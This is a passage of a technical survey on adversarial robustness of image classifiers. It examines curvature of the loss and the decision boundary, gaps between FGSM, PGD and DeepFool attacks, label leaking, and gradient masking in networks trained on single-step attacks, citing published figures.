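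| Perturbation | Share of length in the subspace, LeNet | Network-in-Network |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A share of 0.64 means that the subspace holds 41% of the perturbation's squared length, since the squared lengths of perpendicular components add. The subspace has only 6.5% of the dimensions, so the perturbation is strongly concentrated there, though more than half of that squared length lies outside it. Noise within the subspace also changed LeNet's predictions far more often than noise perpendicular to it.

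An image's shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to all the principal directions at the boundary point it reaches. The overlap between adversarial perturbations and principal directions therefore comes from other images. The boundary near many other images curves along the direction that fools the network on the first image.

Jetley and colleagues linked these directions to what the network has learned. For each class, they averaged the Hessian of the logit difference over many boundary points and computed the eigenvectors of the result. They moved images along these eigenvectors and recorded the class scores. Along the most positively curved directions, the score of the associated class rose whichever way the image moved. For example, the network classified other images as frogs after the same faint striped pattern was either added or subtracted. Moving images along negatively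 curved directions took them out of the class, while moving them along flat directions hardly changed any score.

Jetley and colleagues next projected the images onto small sets of directions and measured accuracy. Keeping a relatively small number of the most curved directions per class often preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. Perturbations from several attacks, including FGSM, were concentrated in the directions most useful for classification. An attack confined to a chosen subspace needed only small perturbations if the subspace was useful for classification, and much larger ones otherwise. They concluded that a defence cannot suppress these useful directions without losing accuracy.

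This experiment is also evidence about linearity, because a linear score that rises in one direction must fall in the opposite one. A score that rises both ways is strongly non-linear. If it behaves like a·s², where s is the distance moved from the lowest point, then its slope is 2as and its second derivative is 2a. Both grow with a, which would explain why the steep directions are also the curved ones. Consistent with this, Jetley and colleagues recovered much the same ranking of directions from a collection of adversarial perturbations, without computing any curvature.

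However, perturbations along directions shared by many images are typically much larger than those designed for a single image, so the network can be nearly linear over the shorter distance and symmetric over the longer one. The method also omits the projection onto the boundary, so the curved directions it finds reflect bending of the logit difference along the gradient as well as of the boundary.

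Curvature seems to matter most for universal perturbations, which fool a network on most images with one fixed pattern. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) derives how large such a pattern would have to be if boundaries were locally flat. Smaller patterns work in practice, which the paper explains by directions, shared across images, in which the boundary curves towards the images.

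### Loss curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the curvature of a network's loss before and after training on adversarial examples. They took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained them on perturbed images for another 20 and 10 epochs respectively. They made the perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly makes a linear approximation of the network and steps to the nearest decision boundary predicted by that approximation. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

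They then averaged the sorted eigenvalues over 100 random test images. The original networks had a few large eigenvalues and thousands near zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were much smaller on both datasets, and plots of the loss surface looked much closer to a plane.

For CIFAR-10 they also measured the absolute cosine between the loss gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, averaged over 1,000 test images. It was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The adversarial direction is thus among the most curved. If no eigenvalue is negative, the curvature along the gradient is at least the largest eigenvalue times the squared cosine, which is about 0.18 before fine-tuning and 0.81 after.

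Softmax alone can produce such an overlap, though. Suppose there are two classes and the margin m is exactly linear. Let q be the probability of the wrong class. The gradient of the loss is then −q∇m, and its Hessian is

H = q(1 − q)∇m∇mᵀ.

This matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the gradient, so the overlap is 1. An overlap of 0.90 is close to that of a network with linear logits and two dominant classes. The rise from 0.43 may therefore mean that fine-tuning removed bends in the logits and left mainly the curvature of the softmax. The original network's overlap of 0.43 suggests that its largest eigenvalue came partly from other sources, such as bends in the logits or competition among several classes.

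### How curvature affects the smallest fooling perturbation

To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider two classes and assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise before the decision flips, g the gradient at the clean input, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, with unit eigenvector u. A perturbation of length a raises the loss by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa², so it can't flip the decision until this expression reaches c. A step of length a along u, taken in the uphill direction, raises the loss by |g·u|a + ½νa², so the decision must flip once this reaches c. Solving both equations gives their Theorem 1 for the smallest fooling perturbation r*:

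(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖)/ν ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (√((g·u)² + 2νc) − |g·u|)/ν.

The bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. The table gives them for ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, using the two measured overlaps in the upper bound. The values at zero curvature are limits.

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, overlap 0.43 | Upper bound, overlap 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
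| 8 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A curvature of 2 reduces the lower bound as much as a 62% larger gradient would in a linear loss. (The theorem also includes a simplified lower bound, but it is negative for curvatures of 2 and 8 and therefore useless there.)

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that curvature is harmful, since others had blamed linearity for adversarial examples. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because even with a linear loss the decision flips at a distance of c/‖g‖, which is short if the gradient is large, and positive curvature shortens it further. The theorem does contradict the hope that making the loss more curved would by itself protect a network.

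The bounds hold only for the quadratic approximation. In the two-class example with a linear margin, the loss at the clean input has a slope of 0.144 and a curvature of 1.1, and it must rise by 0.675 to reach the boundary. Both bounds then equal 0.97, but the decision flips at 0.5. The "lower bound" is almost twice the true distance because the curvature rises from 1.1 to 16 between the clean input and the boundary. The same reasoning gives the correct distance of 0.5 when applied to the margin instead of the loss, since the gap is 4, the slope is 8 and the curvature is 0.

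For a smooth loss, the lower bound becomes valid if ν is the largest curvature anywhere the perturbation can reach. With ν = 16, the bound in this example is 0.28, which is conservative. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) takes this approach. It bounds the curvature of a whole network from its layers, then uses that bound to certify a radius within which no perturbation can change the decision.

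Some recent work supports the quadratic model close to the clean input. Teymourian and colleagues observed that accuracy under FGSM changes smoothly, though it doesn't always fall, as ε increases over small values. They concluded that the loss there has a regular curvature that a quadratic can capture. Their result doesn't show that the same quadratic still fits at the decision boundary. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, goes beyond second derivatives by measuring how quickly derivatives grow with their order, but has tested the measure only on MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset.

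### Curvature relative to the gradient

Robust training usually makes gradients smaller, and raw eigenvalues shrink with them even if the function is no closer to linear. The normalized curvature of Srinivas and colleagues corrects for this by dividing the largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + a small constant).

The constant only prevents division by zero. As long as the gradient keeps roughly the same length, the linearization error for a perturbation δ, divided by ‖g‖, is at most about ½ · C_max · ‖δ‖², where C_max is the largest value of C along the perturbation. Over longer distances the gradient can grow, and the error can exceed this bound. In the two-class example, C never reaches 8, so the bound at the decision boundary would be 1, but the error divided by ‖g‖ is 4.2 there.

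They measured all three quantities on CIFAR-100 test images, using a ResNet-18 with softplus activations (β = 1,000) that closely approximate ReLUs. For the adversarially trained version, they used training perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1.

| Average over test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 19.7 | 8.0 | 2.5-fold |
| Hessian norm | 6,062 | 501 | 12-fold |
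| Normalized curvature C | 271 | 64 | 4.2-fold |

The robust network appears 12 times closer to linear when measured by raw curvature, but normalizing for the gradient's length removes about two thirds of that improvement.

Normalized curvature also turned out to be more stable. In the ordinary network, gradients and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while C differed by only about 2.5%. Srinivas and colleagues left the reason for future work. The two-class formula suggests one. With a linear margin,

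C = q(1 − q)‖∇m‖² / (q‖∇m‖) = (1 − q)‖∇m‖.

A network is usually more confident on its training images, so q is smaller there, and the gradient and Hessian shrink in proportion. The factor q cancels in C, leaving almost only the slope of the margin.

The same formula shows a limitation of C, which is not zero even if the logits are exactly linear. C also doubles when the logits double, although it doesn't change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. A network with linear logits could produce roughly the figures in the table if adversarial training made its logit slopes four times smaller and its average q 1.7 times larger. Srinivas and colleagues split the loss Hessian into a part due to the softmax, which depends on the logit gradients, and a part due to bends in the network. They suspect the first part explains why a penalty on gradient length alone reduced C from 271 to 89.

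Multiplying C by the distance at which decisions flip would help separate the two parts. For a linear margin, this product is close to the size of the margin. In the two-class example, the product is 3.9 and the margin is 4. In the networks of Srinivas and colleagues, half of the correctly classified images flip at a distance of about 0.10 after ordinary training and, by extrapolation, about 0.23 after adversarial training. If the distances are in the same units, the product falls only from about 26 to 15. Comparing these values with the networks' margins would show roughly how much curvature the softmax does not explain.

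Boundary curvature offers a check that doesn't depend on the softmax or the scale of the logits. Paiton and colleagues measured it at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images. They used ResNet-50 networks with smooth activations so they could compute exact second derivatives. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially near the images, and a smaller test on a larger network gave consistent results. With or without adversarial training, the boundary curved more within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Adversarial training also had less effect on curvature within the random subspaces.

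The smoother boundary is evidence of a real change in the logits, but here too the comparison is complicated by distance. The median distance from an image to the boundary was about 0.11 in the ordinary network and 0.84 in the robust one. The robust network's boundary would therefore have to have about one-eighth the curvature just to deviate from a plane by the same fraction of the attack's length.

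### Curvature along the way to an adversarial example

Work from 2025 follows curvature along the attack itself. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, study flatness with respect to the weights, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights do. Their measure for the last layer is

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where w is the layer's weights, pⱼ the probability of class j and φ the features that enter the layer. A small change in the features has the same effect on the output as a suitable change in w, so flatness in the weights limits how fast the loss can rise as the input moves. Walter and colleagues prove that a smaller κ guarantees a larger radius within which the loss stays nearly constant. The guaranteed radius levels off as κ approaches zero, so flatness gives only local robustness.

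They tested this by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant for the first part of an attack and then rose sharply. If the layer has no bias term, this scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive constant. The highest logit stays the highest, so every version of the network changes its decision at the same distance. The loss can therefore be a misleading guide to robustness, since its flat region widens while that distance stays the same.

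In a second experiment, Walter and colleagues measured κ at each step of a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. It peaked sharply around the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. The adversarial examples were then in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". A quadratic fitted at the clean image cannot reproduce this rise and fall, but exactly linear logits can, because pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) peaks where two classes are equally likely. In the two-class example, the second derivative of the loss goes from 1.1 to 16 and back to 1.1 while the margin stays linear.

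*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also connects curvature in the weights with curvature in the input. It splits the Hessian into one part from the network's first derivatives and another from its second derivatives, and treats the second part as negligible. For a ReLU network, dropping that part is exact at almost every point, but it ignores the bends between linear pieces, which determine whether the logits stay linear over the length of an attack.

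Transformers differ because, as Walter and colleagues note, attention introduces curvature of its own, so the Hessian of a transformer's logits can be nonzero. Where the activation functions are smooth, researchers could therefore use exact second derivatives to measure how the logits curve along an adversarial direction, without applying the output softmax.

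## The gap between single-step and iterative attacks

Comparing a single-step attack with an iterative one on the same network measures non-linearity indirectly, without second derivatives. FGSM is optimal if the loss gradient is constant within the perturbation budget. So if an iterative attack such as PGD succeeds on images where FGSM fails, the gradient must change somewhere within that budget.

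A small gap between single-step and iterative attacks doesn't show that the loss is locally linear, because FGSM can also be optimal when the loss curves, as in logistic regression. The gap depends on whether the signs of the clean gradient pick out a corner of the box of allowed perturbations where the loss is high, which is a weaker property than linearity.

### FGSM's success on ordinary networks

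Using FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues measured error rates of 89.4% for a maxout network and 99.9% for a softmax classifier, whose logits are exactly linear. For CIFAR-10, they preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5 and used ε = 0.1, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images. The now common ε of 8/255 is smaller, at about an eighth of a standard deviation on unprocessed images. Without an iterative attack for comparison, these results don't show whether the images still classified correctly were robust or FGSM missed their adversarial versions.

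*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares single-step and iterative attacks on ImageNet with the Inception v3 network. Some of the attacks raise the loss for the correct class, and others move towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks, with ε on the 0–255 pixel scale. The iterative attacks change each pixel by 1 per step and take up to 20 steps. Accuracy on clean images was 77% to 78%.

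| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Iteration lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points for FGSM and by 8 to 29 points for the least-likely-class attack. At ε = 4, a single step towards the least likely class lowered accuracy slightly more than five steps of iterative FGSM. The gap therefore depends on the attack's objective as well as on the network. At ε = 16, iterative FGSM left accuracy at 25.9%, although the iterative least-likely-class attack shows that nearly all of the images still classified correctly have adversarial versions within the budget.

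The third row contains more direct evidence of bending. Between ε = 8 and ε = 16, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, so at least 2.3% of the images returned to the correct class as the perturbation grew. This can't happen if the logits are affine along the path, unless clipping pixels to their valid range changes the path's direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, also found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image, even at very large ε. The loss rises at the start of an FGSM path, so at least one wrong class's logit must be gaining on the correct one's. If the logits were affine, it would keep gaining at the same rate and eventually overtake it. The failures are therefore evidence that the logits bend, though possibly only at distances well beyond the usual budgets.

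### Before and after adversarial training

In their study of curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples. The table gives its accuracy at ε = 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

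On the original network, PGD fooled nearly every image that had survived FGSM, and the last 13 steps added almost nothing. After fine-tuning, the gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD was only 4.1 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the change to lower curvature of the loss, which fits the smaller eigenvalues they measured. Qin and colleagues found the same tendency with a direct measure, the linearization error, which fell as they used more PGD steps in training.

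Robust training also narrows the gap by leaving fewer images for PGD to break. Dividing the accuracy that FGSM removes by the accuracy that PGD removes corrects for this. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, reports the figures needed for this calculation for CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD | FGSM's effect as a share of PGD's |
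|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 81.5% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96% |
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 56% |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 85% |
| Adversarial, PGD at 16/255 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 38.0% | 94% |

The two ordinary networks have the same architecture, yet their gaps are 3 and 43 points. All of Gomes's accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images, but sampling error can't explain a 40-point difference. Longer training may have made the logits less linear. It probably also made the network more confident, which alone can weaken FGSM. Whatever the cause, ordinary networks have no single FGSM accuracy, and a linear explanation would look much better on the first network than on the second.

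Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around the same image, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached similar values each time, but the final perturbations were far apart, at angles of about 90° to one another. Some had a negative dot product with the loss gradient at the clean image, so they would have lowered the loss if it were linear. Perturbations also correlated less with this gradient as the perturbation budget grew.

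With a constant gradient, every run would end in the same corner of the box. Affine logits followed by a softmax allow more end points, roughly one for each of the nine wrong classes, but at least one in nine pairs of runs would still end at the same point. Mądry and colleagues found that the distances between end points were typical of random points in the box. If their runs had converged, the logits must be nonlinear within the perturbation budget.

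### Other causes of a gap

PGD can beat FGSM even when the logits are exactly linear, if there are more than two classes. Suppose an attacker can change two coordinates by u and v, each between −1 and 1. The correct class's margin is 2 − 0.5u − 0.5v over class B and 4 − 4u + 2v over class C.

| | u | v | Margin over B | Margin over C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 |
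| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| PGD after 3 steps of 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.31 |
| PGD after 10 steps | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 2.14 |

At the clean input, class B is the more probable of the two wrong classes and determines the sign of the gradient for v. FGSM therefore raises both coordinates and fails. PGD starts in the same direction, but class C catches up as u grows. After three steps, C determines that sign instead, and PGD turns towards the corner where the network errs. The gap is correctly read as a sign that the loss is curved, but the curvature comes entirely from the softmax.

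High confidence can also produce a gap for numerical reasons. Once the correct class's margin exceeds about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the computed gradient can be zero or have the wrong signs. FGSM then has no useful gradient to follow, while PGD may start from a random point where the network is less confident.

Overshooting adds to the gap because FGSM always moves the full distance ε, so it can cross into a wrong class and then back into the correct one. The logits must bend for this to happen, but they may bend only after the decision has flipped, and the linear explanation doesn't depend on their being straight beyond that point. Counting an image as fooled if any shorter step along the same line fools it would remove this effect. DeepFool, which stops at the boundary and uses logits instead of the loss, reduced accuracy on the original ResNet-18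 to 11.0%, compared with 38.0% for FGSM. Overshooting and the choice of loss may therefore explain much of why FGSM does worse, although DeepFool also recomputes its gradients.

The decision boundary is often much closer to the input than the budget allows an attack to move. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the step at which PGD first fooled a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST images. With ε = 0.1, the ordinary network mostly failed after the first update, which changes a pixel by at most 0.025. Each attack began with random noise, which may already have fooled the network on some images. Even so, a comparison of single-step and iterative attacks at the full budget probably reflects mainly what happens beyond the boundary. The attacks behave more alike at smaller budgets, where Cubuk and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD errors follow similar power laws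 before levelling off at larger ε.

### When a small gap is misleading

Gomes's 20-epoch network had a small gap because it was extremely fragile. If a tenth of the perturbation budget is enough to fool a network in the best direction, the full budget is enough to fool it in a rather poor one. Every error also lowers accuracy by the same amount, so the gap is zero if both attacks fool the network on the same images, even if PGD reaches a loss ten times higher.

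A small gap can also mean that both FGSM and PGD are failing. Gomes tested two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, at ε = 8/255. They kept 76.0% and 71.5% accuracy under FGSM and 73.5% and 67.5% under PGD, which would suggest that the networks are nearly linear. But AutoAttack reduced both to 39.0%, whereas it lowered the accuracy of the network trained with PGD at the same budget only from 29.5% to 27.5%. The gap also depends on how many steps PGD runs. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM left 56.1% accuracy, while PGD left 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after 20, giving gaps of 6.1 and 10.3 points.

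The loss would be more informative than accuracy, but it also needs careful interpretation. Durgule reports two adversarially trained networks that had similar mean losses (0.388 and 0.440) and similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%) at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule argues that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness, but the argument compares losses at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2.

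Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the linearization error directly, without comparing attacks, on an ordinary and a PGD-trained ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. The error was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random ones with the same change per pixel. They also set some of a perturbation's coordinates to zero, which reduces its Euclidean length but not its largest coordinate, and found that the error depended strongly on that length. The linear approximation can therefore be much less accurate for one perturbation than for another within the same per-pixel limit.

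### How few steps DeepFool needs

DeepFool tests the linear approximation of the logits without involving the softmax. For a two-class network with score f, each step is

r = −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²,

which is the shortest move that would bring the score to zero if f were affine. DeepFool repeats this until the decision changes, so an affine classifier needs only one step. On networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that fewer than three were typically enough.

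*Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) proves a curvature-based bound on the score left after a step. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, a step of length s leaves a score of at most βs²/2. The score before the step was s‖∇f‖, so the fraction left is at most βs/(2‖∇f‖). For instance, if the gradient can change by no more than 20% over the step, the step removes at least 90% of the score.

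An attack can need few steps even when the score curves considerably along its path. Suppose the score is 1 − t + 0.15t². The first step ends at t = 1 and the second at 1.214, just short of the boundary at 1.225. DeepFool then lengthens its final perturbation by 2%, which carries it across. Two steps are enough even though the boundary is more than a fifth farther away than the initial slope implies, and the slope has fallen by 37% there. If the slope gets steeper along the way, one step is always enough, however strong the curvature.

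The distances are also short. On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's average perturbation changed pixels by at most 0.8% and 1.5% of the image's largest pixel value. That is about 2/255 and 4/255 for an image that uses the full brightness range, so the result provides little evidence about linearity at 8/255.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large per pixel as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Much of this difference could arise without any curvature, because they averaged the perturbations DeepFool fitted to each image but gave FGSM a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of images. In a linear two-class network, if the images' distances to the boundary followed an exponential distribution, that ε would be 2.3 times the average distance.

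On ImageNet, they compared Euclidean lengths and found FGSM's perturbations 13 and 25 times as long as the iterative attack's. A linear network with normally distributed weights would give a ratio of about 3. Curvature is a much more likely cause here, especially since Kurakin and colleagues could not raise FGSM's error on ImageNet above 69% even at ε = 32.

### Why both sides cite the same figures

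A single gradient was enough to fool the original ResNet-18 on most images at 4/255. Random noise is far less effective, and Kurakin and colleagues note that this holds even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial perturbation. Supporters of the linear explanation can cite these results to show how much the clean gradient reveals about the network's weaknesses. However, FGSM failed on 38.0% of images, and PGD then succeeded on nearly all of those, which critics can cite in response.

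Transfer between networks gives the supporter another argument. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) notes that iterative attacks cause more errors on the network they target but transfer less well. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, FGSM examples made for one Inception v3 caused a 52% error rate on a separately trained copy. Iterative least-likely-class examples caused only 32%, although they fooled the original network almost every time. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to one network's parameters. If so, the first gradient captures weaknesses that networks share, while later steps exploit curvature specific to one network.

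A direction can also be much better than noise and still be far from optimal. Suppose all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image affect the logits equally over the length of an attack, and the clean gradient has the right sign for only 60% of them. The wrong changes cancel two thirds of the right ones, so FGSM achieves 20% of the largest possible shift in the logits. Random signs typically achieve 1.8%. In this example, FGSM is about 11 times as effective as noise but only a fifth as effective as the best perturbation.

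## Networks trained on single-step attacks and their misleading gradients

FGSM examples can also serve as training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014, training a maxout network on MNIST with the objective

½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x)))

and recomputing the perturbations as the weights changed. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

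These figures come from attacking each network with its own gradients. FGSM examples made on the original network caused slightly more errors on the retrained network, giving an error rate of 19.6%. If the retrained network's gradient pointed to the worst perturbation, another network's gradient could not cause more errors. The difference is only about 170 of the 10,000 test digits, but differences were much larger in later experiments.

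### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, replacing half of each batch with FGSM examples. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly. An FGSM attack with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale made the images easier to classify, raising accuracy to 88.7%.

Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on many such perturbations can learn to recognise the label from them. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied, and with single-step attacks that don't use the true label. They therefore recommended computing the gradient for the label the network itself predicts, or stepping towards the least likely class. They also re-examined the MNIST classifier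 of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among its errors.

Label leaking is also evidence that the logits are not affine within the perturbation budget. If they were, the probability of the correct class could only fall along the FGSM path.

Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A ResNet trained on FGSM examples had 87.4% accuracy on clean images, 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. A version ten times wider had 90.3%, 95.1% and 0.0%. They add that the loss is often linear enough at smaller ε for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train on.

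*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure of single-step training with backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a pattern to the training data that later triggers a chosen output. It treats both as forms of "trigger overfitting".

But keeping the true label out of the attack does not make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on single-step attacks towards the least likely class, and its accuracy under that attack almost matched its clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy at ε = 16.

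| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against iterative FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting iterative attacks might require much larger networks. They also expected the network to resist attackers without access to its weights, because iterative attacks transfer poorly between networks.

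### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training is meant to minimise the highest loss within the budget, averaged over the data. Single-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM point instead:

ℓ(x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x))).

A sufficiently flexible network can make this quantity small by becoming robust, so that the loss is low everywhere within the budget. The quantity can also be small because the loss bends near the data, so that the gradient there leads FGSM to a harmless point while the loss elsewhere within the budget stays high. This second outcome is possible because the weights determine both the loss and the attack. Tramèr and colleagues call it a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what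 its designers intended. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) likewise describes single-step training as converging to minima where a network only appears robust.

A hypothetical example with one input coordinate shows how little bending this takes. An attacker can shift the coordinate by δ, between −1 and 1, and the network errs when its margin is negative. Compare three networks:

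- ordinary: margin = 3 − 5δ
- robust: margin = 3 − 0.5δ
- masked: margin = 3 − 5δ + 6c(δ), where c(δ) equals δ between −0.1 and 0.1 and stays constant beyond that range.

Two ReLUs and a constant are enough to build the extra term in the masked network. The table gives the margin after each attack.

| Attack | Ordinary | Robust | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| FGSM | −2 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
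| FGSM computed on the ordinary network | −2 | 2.5 | −1.4 |
| Random step of 0.5, then gradient step of 0.5 | −2 or 3 | 2.5 or 3 | −1.4 or 3 |
| Two gradient steps of 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the masked network, the extra term reverses the slope near the clean input, so FGSM moves to δ = −1, where the margin is higher than at the clean input. As in label leaking, the attack makes the input easier to classify. The loss at the FGSM point is 0.0006, compared with 0.079 for the robust network, so single-step training favours the masked network. But the masked network still misclassifies the input at δ = 1. An attacker can find that error with another network's gradient, or half the time with a random first step, but two steps along the masked network's own gradient lead back to the clean input.

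Training can produce such a bend by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent does not account for how the FGSM perturbation will change when the weights change. Each update only lowers the loss at the points FGSM has just generated. If an update happens to make the gradient at the clean input misleading, the training loss stays low and later updates do little to correct the gradient.

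Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured how poorly the training loss distinguishes a robust network from one with masked gradients. A ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 first became robust, but then its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

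A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan interpolated linearly from this average to the failed weights, recomputing the training attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so no loss barrier separated the two solutions, but accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value.

### Attacks that avoid the gradient at the clean image

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave attackers without useful gradients. To get around such defences, they trained a substitute network on the target's answers, computed perturbations on the substitute and applied them to the target. On an MNIST network trained with FGSM at ε = 0.15, direct FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 10.1% of digits, while the substitute's perturbations succeeded on 38.5%. For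 a network trained at ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.9% and 1.3%. They concluded that training on larger perturbations blocks the substitute attack, but these tests didn't include an iterative attack on the target.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues, along with an Inception-ResNet v2 trained the same way. The table shows error rates on 10,000 images at ε = 16/256. Every attack steps towards the least likely class, and "trained" means adversarially trained on single-step attacks.

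| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, trained | Inception-ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception-ResNet v2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, strongest transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random half step, then gradient half step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

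A step along the network's own gradient caused far more errors on ordinary networks than a step transferred from another network, but the transferred step was stronger against adversarially trained networks. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images. A step along its own gradient raised that rate by fewer than 5 percentage points, while a step along another network's gradient raised it by 14. Contrary to expectation, its robustness to single steps along its own gradient did not carry over to transferred attacks.

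The attack with a random start uses half the budget for a random change to each pixel and the other half for a gradient step from there. On a linear network it would have only about half of FGSM's effect, because the random changes mostly cancel. On the trained Inception v3 it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. The shorter gradient step can't explain this increase, since a plain step of half the length produced an error rate of only 25.5% in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. The gradient is far more useful to the attack a short distance from the image than at the image itself.

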